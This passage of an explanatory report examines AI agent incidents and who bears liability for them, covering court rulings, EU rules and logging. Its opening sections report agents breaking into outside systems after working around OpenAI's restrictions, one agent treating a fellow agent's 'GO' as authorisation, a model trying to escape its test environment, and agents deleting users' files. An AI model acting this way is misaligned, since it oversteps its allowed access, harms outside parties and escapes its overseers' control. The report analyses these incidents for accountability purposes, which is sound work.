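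That conclusion assumes that people refuse harmful requests when they see them. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 people by replacing one permission request partway through a session with a clearly dangerous command. According to @IT, only 13.6% stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's alternative, an automatic classifier, blocked 89% of the commands. If people had stopped harmful actions at the same 13.6% rate in Cyera's 344 cases, requiring approval would have prevented about 47 of them.

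Anthropic and Cyera both sell products that their findings support, and Anthropic's testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Approval should also work better when requests are rare and clearly worded. Lemkin had told his agent 11 times not to change anything, so he would surely have refused a request to delete his database. It makes sense to reserve approval for a few irreversible actions and to block actions the agent never needs to take.

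The model's choices mattered more in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. The agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had similar tasks and the same opportunities, but some refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated to attack an outside company but went ahead after a fellow agent sent it the message "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Better permissions could have made the intrusion harder, but these agents had already worked around OpenAI's restrictions.

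Yet a model's choices also depend on the harness. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure in the same exercises, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers, though OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew about the behaviour. Most of the serious break-ins described here occurred when companies were using models internally, before those protections were in place.

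### Why incident counts don't give a rate

Several organisations count incidents, and their totals differ greatly. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* cites the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list kept by Manifold Security, which sells AI security. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the number of incidents given in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. The Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) relies on unnamed sources.

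| Reported by | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ITWeb | Incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022 | 30 |
| IT Brew | Public reports of harmful actions that the operator did not intend, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |
| ITPro | Alleged "loss of control" incidents at OpenAI | 80 |
| RIAMO | Harm to companies without a hacker or a malicious employee, September 2023 to May 2026 | 188 |
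| Mills | Problematic behaviour under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers | Tens of thousands |

The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so the largest number is not necessarily the most alarming. The companies also run an enormous number of tests, and the incident rate depends on how many. Twenty thousand incidents would be 10% of 200,000 runs but only 0.001% of two billion. Mills gives one actual rate, from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5. The model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task.

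The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, while OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three in a single entry. AISI describes 19 actions in ten runs as one incident. Companies may also classify their own cases differently. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security breach, but saw its agents' activity on a public wiki as another example of misbehaviour it had already documented. It disclosed the intrusion promptly and the wiki activity much later.

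Many incidents are never counted. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email, and Anthropic had to tell its victims what had happened. Dramatic harm is also more likely to become public. A deleted database stops a company from working, whereas a refund for the wrong item may go unnoticed. Nearly half of Cyera's damage cases involved deleted data, but this doesn't show that deletion makes up nearly half of all the damage agents do.

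Disclosure delays also distort trends. In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, so a chart drawn in December would miss many incidents from October and November and make those months look safer than they were. Reports can also rise because people look harder for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted it to look through old runs.

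Even a complete list of incidents would explain little without more detail about each one. Only 24% of the disclosures in Manifold's list fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. The agents' own explanations don't supply the missing detail. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files through "carelessness", but a model can produce a plausible apology without any reliable record of why it acted.

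Deployers can use incident reports to decide what to test. After reading about PocketOS, for example, a deployer could put an unneeded access key in an isolated copy of its systems and see whether its agent uses it. If the agent never used the key in 300 independent runs, the deployer could be about 95% confident that the true rate of use was below 1% for that set-up and kind of task.

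## Who answers for an agent's decisions

Four parties usually share control over what an agent does. A developer trains the model, a harness builder supplies the tools and the loop, a deployer writes the policy and grants the permissions, and a user makes the request. One company sometimes fills several roles. OpenAI was running its own model in its own tests when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so nobody doubted whose agents they were. Responsibility is harder to assign when a shop buys a refund agent from a vendor that rents the model from a developer. The shop has to work out who should explain a mistake, who deserves blame and who should pay, and these may be different parties.

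### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could justly answer. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that lists what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

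A machine that changes its own rules after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

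Most of today's agents do not learn in this way. The developer usually finishes training the model before release, and after that mainly the text it reads changes between runs. Two of Matthias's other reasons apply better. Engineers can't read a neural network's rules from its internal numbers, so they infer its behaviour from tests. An agent also acts out of its developer's sight, and the developer may learn of a fault much later, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal.

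An obvious reply is that someone always chose to delegate. A shop that knows its agent misreads one case in 50 runs it knowing that some customers will suffer, though not which ones. Matthias rejects this use of statistics because an average guarantees nothing about any particular lift. That objection may be right about blame for a single error, but it is much less convincing about compensation, since employers and insurers routinely cover losses they can predict only on average. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides this difference.

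He also argues that society can't do without such machines, which would mean people aren't fully free to choose whether to use them. This is plausible for air traffic control but not for a shop that could employ a clerk.

A shop that delegates refunds to an agent accepts the risk of wrong refunds, but it does not obviously accept the risk that the agent will break into a courier's computers to check a delivery date. Whether the shop should answer for the break-in depends on what a careful deployer would have known, and each published incident makes it harder for the shop to claim it was unaware of the risk.

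### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and the people who designed it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers reported the cause as human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but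 she notes that the plant's managers had ignored a recurring blockage and its designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided the following year not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

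A clerk who approves an agent's refunds could easily end up in the same position. In the experiments on oversight, people often accepted faulty work even when they were looking for errors. A company that adds an "approve" button may therefore gain someone to blame but little protection against errors. A fair test is whether the clerk had the information, time and authority to stop the payment. Elish's term does not apply to a clerk who had all three and ignored an obvious error.

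### A thousand wrong refunds

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples buys its refund agent from a vendor, which built the harness around another company's model. The lids crack on a batch of kettles, and 1,000 customers ask for refunds within 30 days of delivery. The shop owes each of them £40.

That week, the shop adds a clause to its policy offering half the price for "damaged accessories", and the vendor moves the agent to a newer model. The new model treats a lid as an accessory. Over the weekend, the agent pays each of the 1,000 customers £20. Every payment is below the £100 limit, so the payment software lets them all through. The shop finds out on Monday when customers complain.

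| Party | Could it have foreseen the error? | Could it have prevented the error? | What records does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Only in general: it knew that the model sometimes misreads policies | Only by making a better model | Its own test results, and perhaps a temporary copy of the requests |
| Vendor | Partly: a new model can interpret old instructions differently | Yes, by keeping the old model until the shop had tested the new one | Model version, instructions and tool calls |
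| Shop | Yes, if it had asked what counts as an accessory | Yes, by rerunning old cases or checking the first few refunds under the new clause | Orders, payments and versions of the policy |
| Clerk on duty | Not without knowing about both changes | Only if the screen showed the sudden run of half refunds | Whatever was on the screen |
| Customers | No | No | Their messages and bank statements |

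The shop answers to its customers. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 entitles customers to a full refund if they reject faulty goods within 30 days, and they don't have to prove whose mistake caused an underpayment. The shop must pay the missing £20,000, which it already owed, plus the cost of correcting the refunds.

If the agent had instead paid each customer £20 too much, the shop would have lost £20,000 at once. The law often lets a business reclaim money it paid by mistake, but pursuing a reluctant customer would cost far more than £20. The shop could try to recover its loss from the vendor, though software contracts commonly cap such claims. If the shop pays the vendor £500 a month and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most £6,000.

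The shop was probably in the best position to prevent the error, because it wrote the unclear clause and could easily have tested it. But only the vendor's records show that the model changed in the same week. Without them, the shop might blame its own policy for a failure that the old model would not have produced.

### From a chatbot's words to an agent's actions

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

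In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

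The ruling does not bind other courts, and it covers only part of what an agent can do. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care and a customer who reasonably relied on the statement. The kettle customers did not rely on anything the agent told them. Their claim is simpler, because the shop did not pay what it owed. The ruling helps least when an agent enters an outsider's computers, because the outsider has neither a contract with the deployer nor a statement to rely on.

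The tribunal's rejection of the separate-entity argument applies more easily to agents. If a company can't disown its chatbot's statements, it probably can't disown a payment its agent made. However, Air Canada had given the tribunal little evidence about how its chatbot worked. A company that could prove it had tested its agent carefully might have a better defense against a claim of negligence, but that proof wouldn't help it against a claim for a debt.

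California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Neither the vendor nor the shop could use this defence in California.

Under AB 316, a vendor can't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that its agent acted by itself. But a customer who sues for negligence still has to prove it, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, other people's fault and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Foreseeability is the core of Matthias's argument, and a vendor can still argue that no careful company would have predicted what the agent did.

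### European rules on products and oversight

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules help people who have no access to an agent's logs.

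The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer who received £20 too little could not use it. A private user whose agent erased family photographs might have a claim if there was no backup, but a professor who lost lecture notes probably would not, because he used them for work. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so claimants have to check the national version.

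A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in cases outside the product rules. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

The EU's AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and the law specifically mentions automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A company that followed these rules properly would be less likely to have its supervisors blamed for failures they had little control over.

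None of these duties applies yet. An amending law adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws. A shop's refund agent would generally not count as high-risk even then.

### Contracts that software makes

An agent can commit its deployer to a deal under laws that predate language models. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. When Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking, for example, the grocer had good reason to treat the order as its customer's, and the customer's complaint was with OpenAI.

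Mistakes are harder to deal with because a contract may be invalid if one side knew that the other was making a serious mistake, and a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known and intended, and held in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them.

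They could do this because the programs were deterministic, so they always did what the programmer had written. But nobody writes the rule a language model uses to accept a price, so a court would need another test. That test might be based on what the deployer knew when it set the agent's instructions and limits, or what it learned afterwards.

The UN's commission on trade law offers one solution in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under an optional article, someone dealing with an automated system can't rely on its action if they knew, or should have known, that the deployer could not reasonably have expected it. A customer who talks an agent into selling a £400 coffee machine for £4 would probably lose the deal, but one who receives a mistaken 20% discount might keep it. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

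### Permission to act on another company's site

A shopper can give an agent the password to her Amazon account, but Amazon may not want the agent on its site. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional agent that shops for the user. The agent sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

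In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, though she had called the question close. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The main question in Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) is who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that "whoever" means a person or company, not a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon's site with help from the agent.

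Neither side had a precedent that fitted well. Amazon relied on a case in which Facebook had defeated a company that caused messages to be sent through its users' accounts, but the court said the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it. Perplexity cited a case about a browser extension that passively collected data its users had already received, but Perplexity's agent did more than that. The court resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favour, partly because the same statute defines a crime, and on Amazon's reading ordinary shoppers might be guilty of helping Perplexity to commit it.

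The ruling does not establish that a user's permission is enough, because the court never decided the question of authorisation. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence, and noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another request from Amazon in September.

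Amazon then relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation matters because the ruling depends on how Perplexity's system works, and Smith wrote that different facts could change the result. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads proceed.

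Moffatt's case and Perplexity's come from different countries and areas of law, but they are compatible. In both, the judges treated the software as a tool and attributed its actions to whoever was using it for their own purposes. Air Canada used a chatbot to serve its customers, and the shoppers used an agent to buy things. By the same reasoning, the shop is responsible for its refund agent.

The reasoning works less well when an agent does something its user never wanted. Suppose a shopper asks for the cheapest kettle and the agent breaks into a retailer's private price list. Neither the shopper nor the company that made the agent intended this, so a law against intentional access might not apply to either of them. The retailer would then have to show that one of them had been careless.

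### Regulators and voluntary standards

A regulator can investigate before any injured person sues. The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported the inquiry on 30 September. About two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC also planned to subpoena other organisations.

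These subpoenas are requests for evidence, not findings that either company broke the law. They could still be useful, because most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies themselves.

Other governments and agencies have published voluntary guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that companies limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before release, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent and keep monitoring it, and tell users what it can do. Companies remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow the framework.

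In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what they may do and trace their actions to a responsible person. NIST's standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal weight if courts use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

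### What makes an agent's actions traceable

To assign responsibility, an investigator has to know which agent acted and for whom. If the refund agent logs in with a clerk's account, the payment records will show its 1,000 refunds as the clerk's. The shop should give the agent its own account, and each entry in the records should name the agent, the person or department it acted for and the permission it used.

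A browser normally identifies itself to a website by sending a short label called a user-agent string. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity centered on Perplexity's decision not to use a label that revealed its agent. Constantin reports that Amazon made the same complaint when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026. Any program can send a false label, so reliable identification requires something harder to forge, such as a cryptographic signature.

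Identification has a drawback for users, because a site that can recognise agents can also block them. Amazon has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to block competitors' agents, because it sells its own AI shopping tools. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which a dominant site may refuse them.

Logs should make it possible to reconstruct a run without relying on the agent's explanation of it. For the wrong refunds, that means recording the following:

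- the version of the model, the instructions and the refund policy;
- every tool call, with its arguments and its result;
- any approval, along with what the person saw on the screen at the time;
- every change to the agent's permissions, and who made it.

The agent must not be able to edit these records. They will contain customers' messages and addresses, so a shop can't keep everything forever. When several companies are involved, the contract should require the vendor to hand over its logs after an incident, because the shop may otherwise have to sue to get them.

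Limits on an agent's authority also make responsibility clearer, because someone had to choose them. The £100 ceiling did not stop 1,000 small errors. The shop could also have made the agent pause after 50 refunds under any new clause until a clerk had checked ten of them. If all 50 were wrong and the clerk had only a 39% chance of noticing each error, the chance of catching at least one in the ten would have been about 99% (1 − 0.61^10). That chance would be lower if the clerk also thought of a lid as an accessory.

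Prompt incident reports matter because victims can't preserve their own logs, change their passwords or make a claim until they know that something has happened. The vendor may also serve 40 other shops with the same model and similar policies, and an early warning could help them avoid the same mistake.

### Proving fault when runs vary

The thousand wrong refunds would be fairly easy to investigate because the agent made the same mistake every time. An engineer could rerun a few cases with the old and new models, and with the old and new policies, to find out which change caused the mistake.

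Rare errors are much harder to demonstrate by rerunning the agent. Suppose the agent misreads a clause in only 2% of runs, and one of those runs costs a customer a large sum. If an expert reruns the case ten times, the agent will probably get it right every time. The vendor could present this as evidence that its product works, although an agent with a 2% error rate would usually produce the same result.

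In a negligence case, the customer usually has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the loss. If the customer claims that the shop failed to test the clause, the outcome may depend on how many test runs a careful shop would have done. A test of 20 runs has a 33% chance of exposing a 2% error rate. The chance passes 50% at 35 runs and reaches 87% at 100. A shop that skipped a 20-run test could therefore argue that the test would probably have found nothing.

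A similar problem arises when a vendor changes the model. Suppose the old model got 2% of refunds wrong, and the new one makes all the same errors plus others, for a total of 3%. The change caused a third of the wrong refunds, but if nobody can tell which ones, each customer can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused their loss, which falls short of "more likely than not". Every customer could lose a negligence claim against the vendor, even though the vendor's decision certainly harmed some of them. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 3%, the chance would be two in three, and every customer could win.

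Customers who have a contract with the shop avoid this problem because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Nor do they under product liability, though they still have to show that a defect caused the damage. The problem mostly affects outsiders without a contract and shops trying to recover losses from their vendors. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation in other kinds of cases, such as those of workers exposed to asbestos by several employers, but it is unclear whether they would do so for an agent.

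These calculations also require rerunning the old model. Developers withdraw old models, sometimes within a year or two, and a lawsuit can easily take longer. A shop could require its vendor to keep the old version available for a fixed period after each change, or at least to run both versions on the same few hundred cases before switching and save the results.
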